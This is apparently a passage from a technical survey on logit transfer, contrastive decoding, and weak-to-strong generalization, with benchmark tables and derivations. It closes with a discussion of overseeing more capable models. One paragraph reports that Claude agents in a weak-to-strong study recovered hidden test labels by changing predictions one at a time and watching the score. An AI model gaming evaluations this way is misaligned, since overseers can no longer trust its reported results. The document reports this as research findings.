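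Guided models also fail in ways that suggest the style transferred without the skill to support it. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The guided model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This error hid the pattern it needed, which is that losing positions repeat every five tokens. It kept checking pile sizes one at a time, although the problem covered all piles up to 2,024. On a geometry problem, it rederived the same condition for more than 1,000 tokens of text and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the strength when the text starts to loop, but have not tested this.

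### Comparing the guided model with its guide

The share of the gap recovered can make logit transfer look more effective than it is, because the guide may already close much of the gap by itself. Averaging the six tests in each study gives a fuller comparison:

| Large model and guide | Large alone | Guide alone | Guided | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with 14B (*RAST*) | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
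| Qwen2.5-32B with 7B (*RAST*) | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with 7B (*RAST*) | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with 1.5B (ThinkLogit) | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 51.7 to 60.2 |

In the first row, the guided model recovers 81% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 32B model. But the 14B guide alone recovers 61%, so the guided model scores only 2.7 points higher than the guide. In all three *RAST* rows, the guide is smaller than the large model but scores higher on the tests. A user who had both would therefore run the guide, and would add the large model only if the improvement justified the extra computation.

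Guided decoding takes considerable computation. The first combination runs 60 billion parameters for every token, more than four times as many as the guide alone, so the guide could write about four solutions with the same computation. The relevant comparison would be a majority vote over the guide's own solutions, but Ouyang and colleagues report majority votes only for the guided model and the RLVR-trained 32B model. With ThinkLogit, the guide could write about 23 solutions with the computation needed for one guided solution of the same length.

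ThinkLogit's lead over its guide is larger, at 9.4 points, partly because the guide is so much smaller. The token limit may also exaggerate the lead. It is a quarter of what DeepSeek allowed, and the guide tends to write long solutions, so some were probably cut off. ThinkLogit closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000. If fine-tuning on 1,000 examples beats logit transfer by nine points, the method is mainly useful to people who can't tune the large model at all.

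Replacing the 1.5B pair with a better 7B pair raised the large model's guided accuracy from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC 2023. The researchers conclude that the guide passes on specific reasoning ability and not only a style. That may be right, but they don't report the 7B guide's score alone. If it is above 35.8% on AIME 2024, combining the guide with the large model made it less accurate on that test.

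The hardest test of logit transfer is a large model that is already much better than the guide. Zhang and colleagues tried this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the large model. The untuned small model was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the guide was DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of it that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the guide scored 30.0% and the large model 45.8%. With guidance, the large model scored 47.5%, and its AIME 2025 score went from 35.0% to 37.9%. These gains are only four and seven extra correct answers out of 240, too few to rule out chance.

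The guided 32B model compares more favourably when many solutions are sampled. Ouyang and colleagues found that its pass@k equalled or exceeded that of the RLVR-trained model on all six tests. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of solutions a model produces, and guidance seems to narrow it less. They attribute this to combining several models' knowledge. With majority voting, however, the guided model still trailed on AIME and AMC.

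ThinkLogit runs three models, but this slowed generation only from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second in a simple implementation that ran them one after another. The two 1.5B models add about a tenth to the parameter count and fit on the same two processors as the large model. The time per answer increases by a larger proportion, because the method is meant to make the large model write longer solutions.

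### Training the guide for a particular large model

ThinkLogit and RAST mostly rely on small models that others had already trained and published. A variant, ThinkLogit-DPO, trains the guide further to work better with one particular large model. The researchers had both models solve the same training problems and collected pairs of solutions in which one model was right and the other wrong. They then trained the guide on 10,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), teaching it to prefer the correct solution whichever model had written it. The large model's weights stay fixed, so the paper still describes that model as untrained, but the method as a whole is no longer training-free.

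The extra training raised the average over the four mathematics tests from 39.8% to 41.5%, and the science score from 41.8% to 42.4%. The programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the training pairs were mathematics problems.

Most ways of training the guide made the guided model less accurate than leaving the guide unmodified. On AMC 2023, the guided model scored 62.2% with the unmodified guide and 63.7% with the full method. Training the guide only on pairs in which it was right and the large model wrong gave 57.2%, and training it only on the reverse gave 51.9%. A stronger guide is not necessarily more useful, since fine-tuning the guide on its own correct solutions made it a better solver by itself but lowered the guided model's score to 55.6%.

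### Steering toward shorter reasoning

DoubtLess, which Luo and Chen published in October 2026, uses the same sum to cut repeated checks from a large model's reasoning. Instead of a tuned and an untuned model, it uses one small model under two instructions:

large + 5 × (small told to be brief − small told to double-check)

Using Qwen3-0.6B to steer Qwen3-32B this way shortened the reasoning by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The guide needs no training, because an instruction creates the difference between the two predictions.

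A strength of 5 would be risky if the small model could promote any token, so Luo and Chen restrict the choice to tokens in the large model's top-p set. They also leave the large model's score for ending its reasoning unchanged. The reasoning gets shorter because the small model lowers the scores of words such as "But" and "However" that would start another check, so the large model stops more often instead.

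This works because of the small model's timing. On correct solutions to AIME 2025 problems, its two predictions differed about seven times as much after the answer first appeared as before. Another method simply bans such words, whether or not the answer has appeared. The ban removed only 20% of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points overall and by 14.4 points on AIME 2025.

Luo and Chen also ran a control that is rare in this literature. They kept the size of every adjustment but assigned each one to a random permitted token. This changed the length of the reasoning by only 1%, so the effect depends on which tokens the small model raises and lowers.

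Using Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-4B as the small model instead of the 0.6B model, at the same strength, shortened the reasoning on AIME 2025 by almost 60% and lowered accuracy. Doubling the strength with the 0.6B model lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. A strength of −5 made the reasoning 26% longer.

Asking Qwen3-32B to be brief cut its reasoning on AIME 2025 by 28%, nearly as much as DoubtLess did (29%), but on the hardest competition the request cut only 13%, compared with 31%. The two methods differed more on models that are less responsive to such a request. On two competitions, DoubtLess removed 25% of EXAONE-4.0's reasoning and 40% of Granite-4.2's, while the request removed 8% and 14%. Even with the extra model, DoubtLess took 24% less time per problem than ordinary decoding because the large model wrote fewer tokens.

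### Scoring chunks of text

Adding logits requires access to the large model's scores and, without a mapping, a shared vocabulary. Weak-to-strong search, the 2024 method of Zhou and colleagues, avoids both requirements by using the small pair only to judge text that the large model has already written:

1. The large model writes several short continuations of the current text, each a few tokens long.
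2. The tuned and untuned small models each compute the log-probability of the whole text so far, and the score is the tuned value minus the untuned one.
3. The search keeps the highest-scoring texts, discards the rest, and repeats until the answers are complete.

Suppose the tuned model gives one text a log-probability of −8 and the untuned model gives it −10, while a second text gets −6 from the tuned model and −5 from the untuned one. Subtracting the untuned value from the tuned one gives scores of 2 and −1. The search keeps the first text, although both small models assign the second a higher probability, because the score measures only what tuning changed.

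Judging an unfinished answer is usually unreliable, because a promising start can end badly. Zhou and colleagues argue that the log-ratio avoids much of this problem. Under the reward interpretation from an earlier section, the log-ratio of a partial answer reflects the expected reward if an ideally tuned model completed it, though real small models only approximate that ideal.

The main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Zhou and colleagues used a published 7B model and its untuned version as the small pair. The win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose weights are not public, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The guide's own win rate was only about 10%, so unlike in *RAST*, the guide was weaker than the models it steered. However, the test measures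 general helpfulness and provides only weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

The search can select only from what the large model generates, so it can't introduce a token that the large model would never produce. It also needs many samples, since keeping four texts and extending each in four ways takes 16 continuations at every step. The researchers therefore compared it with picking the best of 16 complete answers.

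### Guidance passed as text

Two methods from the second half of 2026 use text instead of logit arithmetic to let small models guide the large one. Text works with any vocabulary, and it can carry a specific idea, such as a substitution that simplifies an equation. But once a small model's mistake is in the context, the large model has to detect it, whereas logit transfer balances the small model's influence against the large model's scores at every token.

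*CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects small models' mistakes in advance. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters each attempted about 15,000 training problems five times. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the type of error in each wrong solution and wrote a critique of it. When a larger Qwen2.5 model is given a new problem, its prompt includes up to five of these critiqued solutions. One version chooses examples of the errors most common in the model family, and the other asks the large model which errors it is likely to make.

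With the first version, Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.0% on MATH, compared with 80.5% when the prompt contained five correct solutions and 83.2% for a majority vote over five attempts. The lead over voting is small but statistically significant (p = 0.018). On GSM8K and the three competitions, the differences from the best alternative were not significant. CritICL needs only one attempt per problem, so even matching a vote over five is useful.

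The small models' share of the gain is less clear. The average over four tests was 56.8% with five correct solutions in the prompt and 59.9% with CritICL. Showing the wrong solutions without critiques gave 57.3%, so the small models' raw mistakes account for little of the gain. Critiques matched to the wrong error types gave 57.8%. The benefit depends mostly on pairing a critique with an error the large model tends to make. GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, not a small Qwen model.

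The same study offers evidence on whether weak and strong models make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues ranked error types by frequency and found that the ranking for the three small Qwen models together had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with only 0.46 for small Llama models. This supports choosing a weak model from the same family as the strong one for contrastive decoding. However, it shows only that the models make similar kinds of mistakes, and contrastive decoding needs them to prefer the same wrong token at the same point.

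*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a small model and a large one write a single chain of thought together. The small model, called the teacher, is first trained alongside a frozen copy of itself. In the experiments with Qwen3, the two take turns adding up to 256 tokens at a time, and the frozen copy writes the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the teacher when that answer is correct, so the teacher learns to write passages that help its partner, whether or not it could solve the problem alone. A larger model then replaces the frozen copy without further training.

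The Qwen3 results show why the teacher needs this training. They cover 128 questions in each subject, with a 1.7B teacher and a 4B model that writes the answer:

| Teacher | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Taking turns with an ordinary small model made the larger model perform worse, and a teacher trained to solve problems by itself did the most harm in mathematics. With the Allspark teacher, the larger model performed about as well as it did alone. It answered two more logical reasoning questions correctly, but the researchers had used the same questions to choose which version of the teacher to keep.

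Larger models benefited more on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The teacher was Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab. It raised the full-size Inkling's best score from 78.1% to 81.6% on 96 puzzles with three attempts each. It also raised Kimi K2.6's score by 11.5 points. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points with medium reasoning and 5.2 points with full reasoning.

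Part of these last gains may come from how the test handled unfinished reasoning. When a pair reached its token limit, the program ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, but a model working alone had to finish by itself. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they compare whole procedures. They also did not test these larger models with an untrained teacher, a control that was informative with Qwen3. Giving the lone model the same forced ending would show how much of the 11.5 or 17.7 points came from the teacher's words.

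## How contrastive decoding relates to weak-to-strong generalization

The small models in the last section steered a larger model without changing its weights. In weak-to-strong generalization, the larger model instead trains on labels from a small model. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced the method to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

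### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate answers and reinforcing the kinds that get high ratings. This works when people can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a highly capable system writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers may not be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. Their ratings would then contain mistakes, and training could teach the system to repeat them.

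The OpenAI researchers studied a measurable version of this problem, using a small model as the supervisor instead of people. They had correct labels for every task, so they could measure how much the strong model outperformed its supervisor. People supervising work they can't judge wouldn't have these labels.

A strong model could learn to imitate its weak supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. It may do better because pretraining has already taught it a lot about the task, so the weak labels only have to show it which task to perform.

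### Performance gap recovered

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 60%. A student that matches its supervisor's accuracy has a PGR of 0%. The measure is noisy when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by 50 points.

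Performance gap recovered (PGR) is stricter than the share of the gap reported for logit transfer, because PGR measures the gap from the weak model's score. For Qwen2.5-32B with a 14B guide, PGR would be 51% instead of 81%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* covers three kinds of task, using base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude:

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
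|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | A yes-or-no answer | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the results were worst for reward modeling. This task is the closest to real oversight, because developers use reward models to turn human ratings into a training signal. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

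One change to the training added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction differs from the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, also helped. No method worked in every setting.

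More recent work has closed most of the gap on one small benchmark. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then reached 97% for about $18,000.

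The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly served as a tuning set. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another method relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained predictions and failed on programming, where those predictions were much worse. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the better methods to Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

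### What the student learns from flawed labels

The OpenAI researchers found evidence that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. They trained a linear classifier on the strong model's internal representations, using correct labels, and it averaged 72% on a subset of the language tests. When the strong model had first been trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, so that training had made the correct answers easier to read from the representations. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

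Students must also have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with the weak labels more often than those labels were right. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tests, stopping training at the best moment would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

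Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for human supervisors. A language model pretrained on human writing is good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, whereas the students in these experiments had little training in predicting small models' outputs. Imitation could therefore be a bigger problem with human supervisors.

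*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges this difference and a second one. The pretraining data contained human writing on many of the test topics, so the students had probably been trained on good answers to similar questions. Nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability, so a model's knowledge of those answers may be harder to elicit.

### Disagreement and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's gain is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the weak labels. Their theorem concerns the prediction of numbers and measures every error as an average squared difference:

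student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak model's. Suppose the right answer to two questions is 5, and the student represents them identically, so it must give both the same answer. The weak model answers 4 and 8, and the student's closest fit to those labels is 6 for both.

- The weak model's error is (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5.
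- The student's error is (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1.
- The misfit is (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4, which is exactly the improvement.

If the weak model had answered 6 and 6, the student would have reproduced its answers exactly, so the misfit would have been zero and the student would have gained nothing. The student can avoid only the weak model's mistakes that its own representation can't reproduce.

The proof treats the student as the function closest to the weak model among those the student can learn. It assumes that this set of functions contains the right answer and that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The inequality then follows from a version of the Pythagorean theorem. The assumption about averages holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer, but may not hold when training changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students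 that can only approximate the right answer and see limited data. It has extra error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the amount of data grows.

The theorem applies only to a student that matches the labels as closely as it can. Disagreement alone does not help, because a student that ignored the labels and guessed would often disagree with them and gain nothing.

Later work extends the result to classification, which is closer to what language models do. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) measures misfit as the KL divergence between the two models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long, which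 fits the falling accuracy in OpenAI's experiments.

### Opposite uses of the weak model

Contrastive decoding and weak-to-strong generalization both gain where the strong and weak models disagree, but they use the weak model in opposite ways. In weak-to-strong generalization, the strong model is trained on the weak model's answers, and the gain comes from its failure to copy the weak model's mistakes. Contrastive decoding steers the strong model away from the weak model's predictions, without a label or checker to identify the right answer.

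The two methods therefore need different weak models. Better supervisors led to a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) in OpenAI's language tests, but a better weak model can reduce the strong model's performance in contrastive decoding, as the fully trained 7B model did with LLaMA-65B.

The number example shows why a gain from weak-to-strong training doesn't imply a gain from contrastive decoding. After training, the student answers 6 and 6, while the weak model answers 4 and 8. A contrast with β = 0.5 moves the student's answers away from the weak model's by half their difference, to 7 and 5, which raises the student's error from 1 to 2. This kind of contrast raises the error by β² times the misfit whenever the functions a student can learn form a linear space that contains the right answer, as they can when training adjusts only the last layer.

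The student has already discarded the mistakes it can't represent. Its remaining error is 1 on both questions. The weak model has the same error on average (its answers also average 6), so moving away from the weak model can't remove it. The calculation uses numerical answers instead of token scores, and real students don't fit their labels perfectly. It also contrasts a student with its own supervisor, which contrastive decoding doesn't normally do.

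### Training on the difference between two models

Several methods combine the two approaches by training a model on a contrast. ConG, the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, applies the contrast to the weak model and uses the resulting text to train the strong one:

1. Tune a small model on preferences, and keep the version from before tuning.
2. Generate answers with contrastive decoding, with the tuned version as the strong model and the earlier version as the weak one.
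3. Fine-tune the larger model on those answers.
4. Have the larger model write its own answers, and use DPO to make it prefer the contrastive ones.

The researchers tested this with 3-billion-parameter supervisors from the same model families as the students. The scores below are averages over two tests of how well a model follows instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Strong model | Before training | Ordinary text from the tuned weak model | Contrastive text | Contrastive text and DPO |
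|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.2 | 35.9 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 26.5 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 41.6 |

The middle columns are the most informative because they compare training on text from the same weak model with and without the contrast. Training on ordinary text barely helped, and training on contrastive text added 9.5 to 12.1 points more. The best contrast strengths were equivalent to β between 1 and 2.3. A supervisor closer in size to the student also gave larger gains.

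ConG did not improve reasoning. GSM8K accuracy went from 80.4% to 80.2% for Qwen and from 75.3% to 75.7% for Llama. Ordinary weak supervision lowered the original scores to 75.3% and 71.1%, a drop that ConG avoided. This is plausible because the small models' tuning had taught them which answers people prefer, and the contrast amplified what they had learned.

*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a contrast to train the strong model directly. The strong models were five specialized mathematics and reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the weak model was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-0.5B. The strong model wrote up to the first 128 tokens of its solutions to GSM8K training problems. Wherever the KL divergence between the two models' predictions exceeded 0.4, *LightReasoner* computed the 2022 version of the contrast and trained the strong model to reproduce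 it, without checking whether any solution was right.

These are the average accuracies on seven tests, next to those from fine-tuning on solutions with correct answers:

| Strong model | Before | Fine-tuned on correct solutions | LightReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.4 | 50.1 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.3 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
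| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

LightReasoner did at least as well as fine-tuning on correct solutions for four of the five models, and took about half an hour instead of about four hours for the smaller ones. But the two Instruct models, which Qwen's developers had already tuned to answer questions, gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 42.5% to 70.6% on GSM8K, while its Instruct version started at 84.8%. Much of the gain probably comes from abilities that ordinary tuning also brings out. For the DeepSeek model, nearly half of the total gain comes from one of the seven tests.

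Training on a contrast also makes its mistakes permanent, including the "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues described. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when both models reason incorrectly, their predictions can still differ enough for the faulty reasoning to enter the training set. They reduce this risk by choosing easy problems and using only the start of each solution, but these choices also limit the method to problems the strong model can mostly solve.

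### Weak-driven learning and the same formula

Weak-driven learning, the method by Chen and colleagues that mixes an old checkpoint's logits into training, is closely related to contrastive decoding, although it adds the weak model's scores instead of subtracting them.

Suppose the weak model stays frozen and training succeeds, so that the mixture reproduces a target distribution exactly. Write s, w and q for the logits of the strong model, the weak model and the target. Then, up to a constant that softmax cancels,

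λs + (1 − λ)w = q

Solving for the strong model gives

s = q/λ − ((1 − λ)/λ) × w

If β = (1 − λ)/λ, then 1/λ = 1 + β, and the equation becomes

s = (1 + β)q − βw

This is O'Brien and Lewis's rule, with the target in place of the strong model. Discarding the weak model after training leaves a model with the contrast built in. An equal mixture (λ = 0.5) corresponds to β = 1, and λ = 2/3 corresponds to β = 0.5.

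For example, take two possible tokens, λ = 2/3, and a target of 80% for the mixture's probability of the right token. If the weak model gives that token 40%, the strong model has to learn to give it 91%. If the weak model gives it 90%, the strong model needs only 73%. But users run the strong model alone, and in the second case it gives the right token a lower probability than it would after ordinary training. Contrastive decoding fails in the same way when the weak model gives the right token a higher probability than the strong model does.

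Training departs from this derivation in two ways. First, Chen and colleagues update both models in their main method, so the equation holds for the weak model's final scores, not those of the original checkpoint. Second, training text contains only one correct token at each position, so the target probability for that token is 100%, which no finite logits can reach. The equation therefore describes the direction of training better than its end point.

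The proposed explanation for the benefit is that mixing the models makes the training updates larger. Training pushes a wrong token down in proportion to its probability, so a strong model that gives the token 1% hardly learns from it. If the weak model gives that token 40%, an equal mixture gives it 7.6%. The strong model receives half of the resulting push, which is still almost four times what it would get alone.

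After the same two passes through the data, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 66.9% on seven mathematics tests with ordinary fine-tuning and 72.8% with weak-driven learning. The best rival method scored 70.8%. The 5.9-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is the largest in the study's main tests, but each comparison is based on a single run. About a quarter of the gain comes from four extra correct answers on two small competitions, each of which counts as much in the average as a larger test.

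The full method also selects training examples by comparing how uncertain the two models are. On Qwen3-4B-Base, selection alone raised the average score on three tests from 54.4% to 56.3%, mixing alone raised it to 58.2%, and both together raised it to 59.9%. Mixing contributed more than selection, but not all of the gain comes from the contrast.

### Learning to reason from weak supervision

OpenAI's experiments used short answers, such as a yes or no or a chess move. Several papers from 2026 study weak supervision of long solutions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a strong model on the change that reinforcement learning had made in a weaker one. The strong model writes its own solutions, and at each step the training favors tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the weak model. A penalty keeps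 the strong model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this training builds logit transfer into the strong model's weights.

The clearest test used a strong model that was already better than its supervisor. R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while the supervisor (JustRL-1.5B, the weak model after reinforcement learning) scored 51.3%. Training the 7B model to imitate JustRL-1.5B lowered its score to about 50%, but training it on the difference between JustRL-1.5B and the weak model before reinforcement learning raised it to 63.1%. The same method raised Qwen3-4B, which started even further above the supervisor, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

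The method also saves computation. In a separate experiment, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model, on 32 processors each. Transferring the change from the smaller model to the larger one took another 4 hours on 8 processors.

The difference between the weak models became less reliable late in long solutions, where the text was unlike anything they would generate. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution gave an average of 48.8% on two years of AIME, compared with 45.6% for the first 6,000. A higher score from the weak pair also sometimes went with lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues warn that when both weak models assign the text a low probability, the ratio of their probabilities can be large without being a useful guide.

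Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, relied less on the weak pair because a change that helped a weak model might not help a stronger one. A program checks the strong model's answers, as in ordinary RLVR. The weak pair only determines which part of each update to enlarge, and that part may follow or oppose the weak model's change. An 8B model reached its 4B supervisor's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, and then surpassed the supervisor.

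*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied weak supervision without a weaker model as the supervisor. The supervision was weak because there were few training problems, some of the answers were wrong, or the reward came from the model's own outputs. When trained on only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

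The Llama models often reached the right answer through steps that didn't support it, which suggests they were memorizing. When half or more of the training answers were wrong, Llama's results on mathematics got worse. So did Qwen's on graph problems, which its pretraining had probably covered less. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on written-out reasoning first let it learn under all three kinds of weak supervision. As in OpenAI's experiments, the result depended heavily on what the student could already do.

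Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. An improvement under weak supervision therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor's signal contained useful information. Comparing it with a shuffled or random signal would help show whether it did.

### Overseeing stronger models

For oversight, the most important difference between these methods is where the judgment of what is right comes from:

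| Method | Signal | Model trained | Who must already know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Weak model's labels | Strong | The weak model, often enough to indicate the task |
| Contrastive decoding | Strong-minus-weak difference | None | Nobody, but the strong model must rank the right token highly |
| ConG | Text from a contrast between two versions of a weak model | Strong | Whoever ranked the answers used to tune the weak model |
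| LightReasoner | Strong-minus-weak difference | Strong | Nobody, with the same condition |
| Weak-driven learning | Correct text, with an old checkpoint's logits mixed in | Both, keeping the strong one | Whoever supplied the correct text |
| Feng and colleagues' method | Change made by reinforcement learning in a weak model | Strong | The program that checked the weak model's answers |

Ordinary contrastive decoding is not a form of oversight. If people took the place of the weak model, the method would push the strong model away from human judgment, even where that judgment was right. Human judgment can guide the strong model only if the contrast is between two weak models that differ because people, or a checker they trust, tuned one of them.

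The case for such a pair is that it lets people apply a small model's correction to a much larger model. They can tune the small model with little compute and test it thoroughly. They can also examine the correction, for example by amplifying the difference between the two versions and reading the resulting text, as Brzozowski and colleagues did. Logit transfer leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so people can adjust the strength of the correction or switch it off. Feng and colleagues also found that the correction can help even when the small model is no better than the large one.

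A small model is easier to test, but only on questions whose answers the testers can judge, and its size doesn't make its internal workings readable. The correction it provides also includes any mistakes introduced by its tuning, and contrastive decoding can amplify them. If raters preferred confident answers to accurate ones, the small model would learn that preference and pass it on to the larger model.

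The method doesn't check answers that the weak model can't judge. Suppose a large model must choose between a valid and a subtly invalid step in a proof that the small model can't follow. The small model may give both steps the same odds before and after tuning. The correction is then zero, and the large model makes the choice unsupervised. If tuning shifted those odds for an unrelated reason, such as a preference for shorter sentences, the correction would favor one step regardless of whether it was valid.

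A PGR near 100% would not settle the matter either, because computing it requires correct labels. All the studies above tested their methods on questions with known answers. Researchers could still learn more from such questions by separating the problems that the weak model sometimes solves from those it never solves, before or after tuning. If the strong model improved on the second group, the correction would extend beyond what the weak model can do. If it improved only on the first, there would be little reason to trust the correction on problems that people can't solve.
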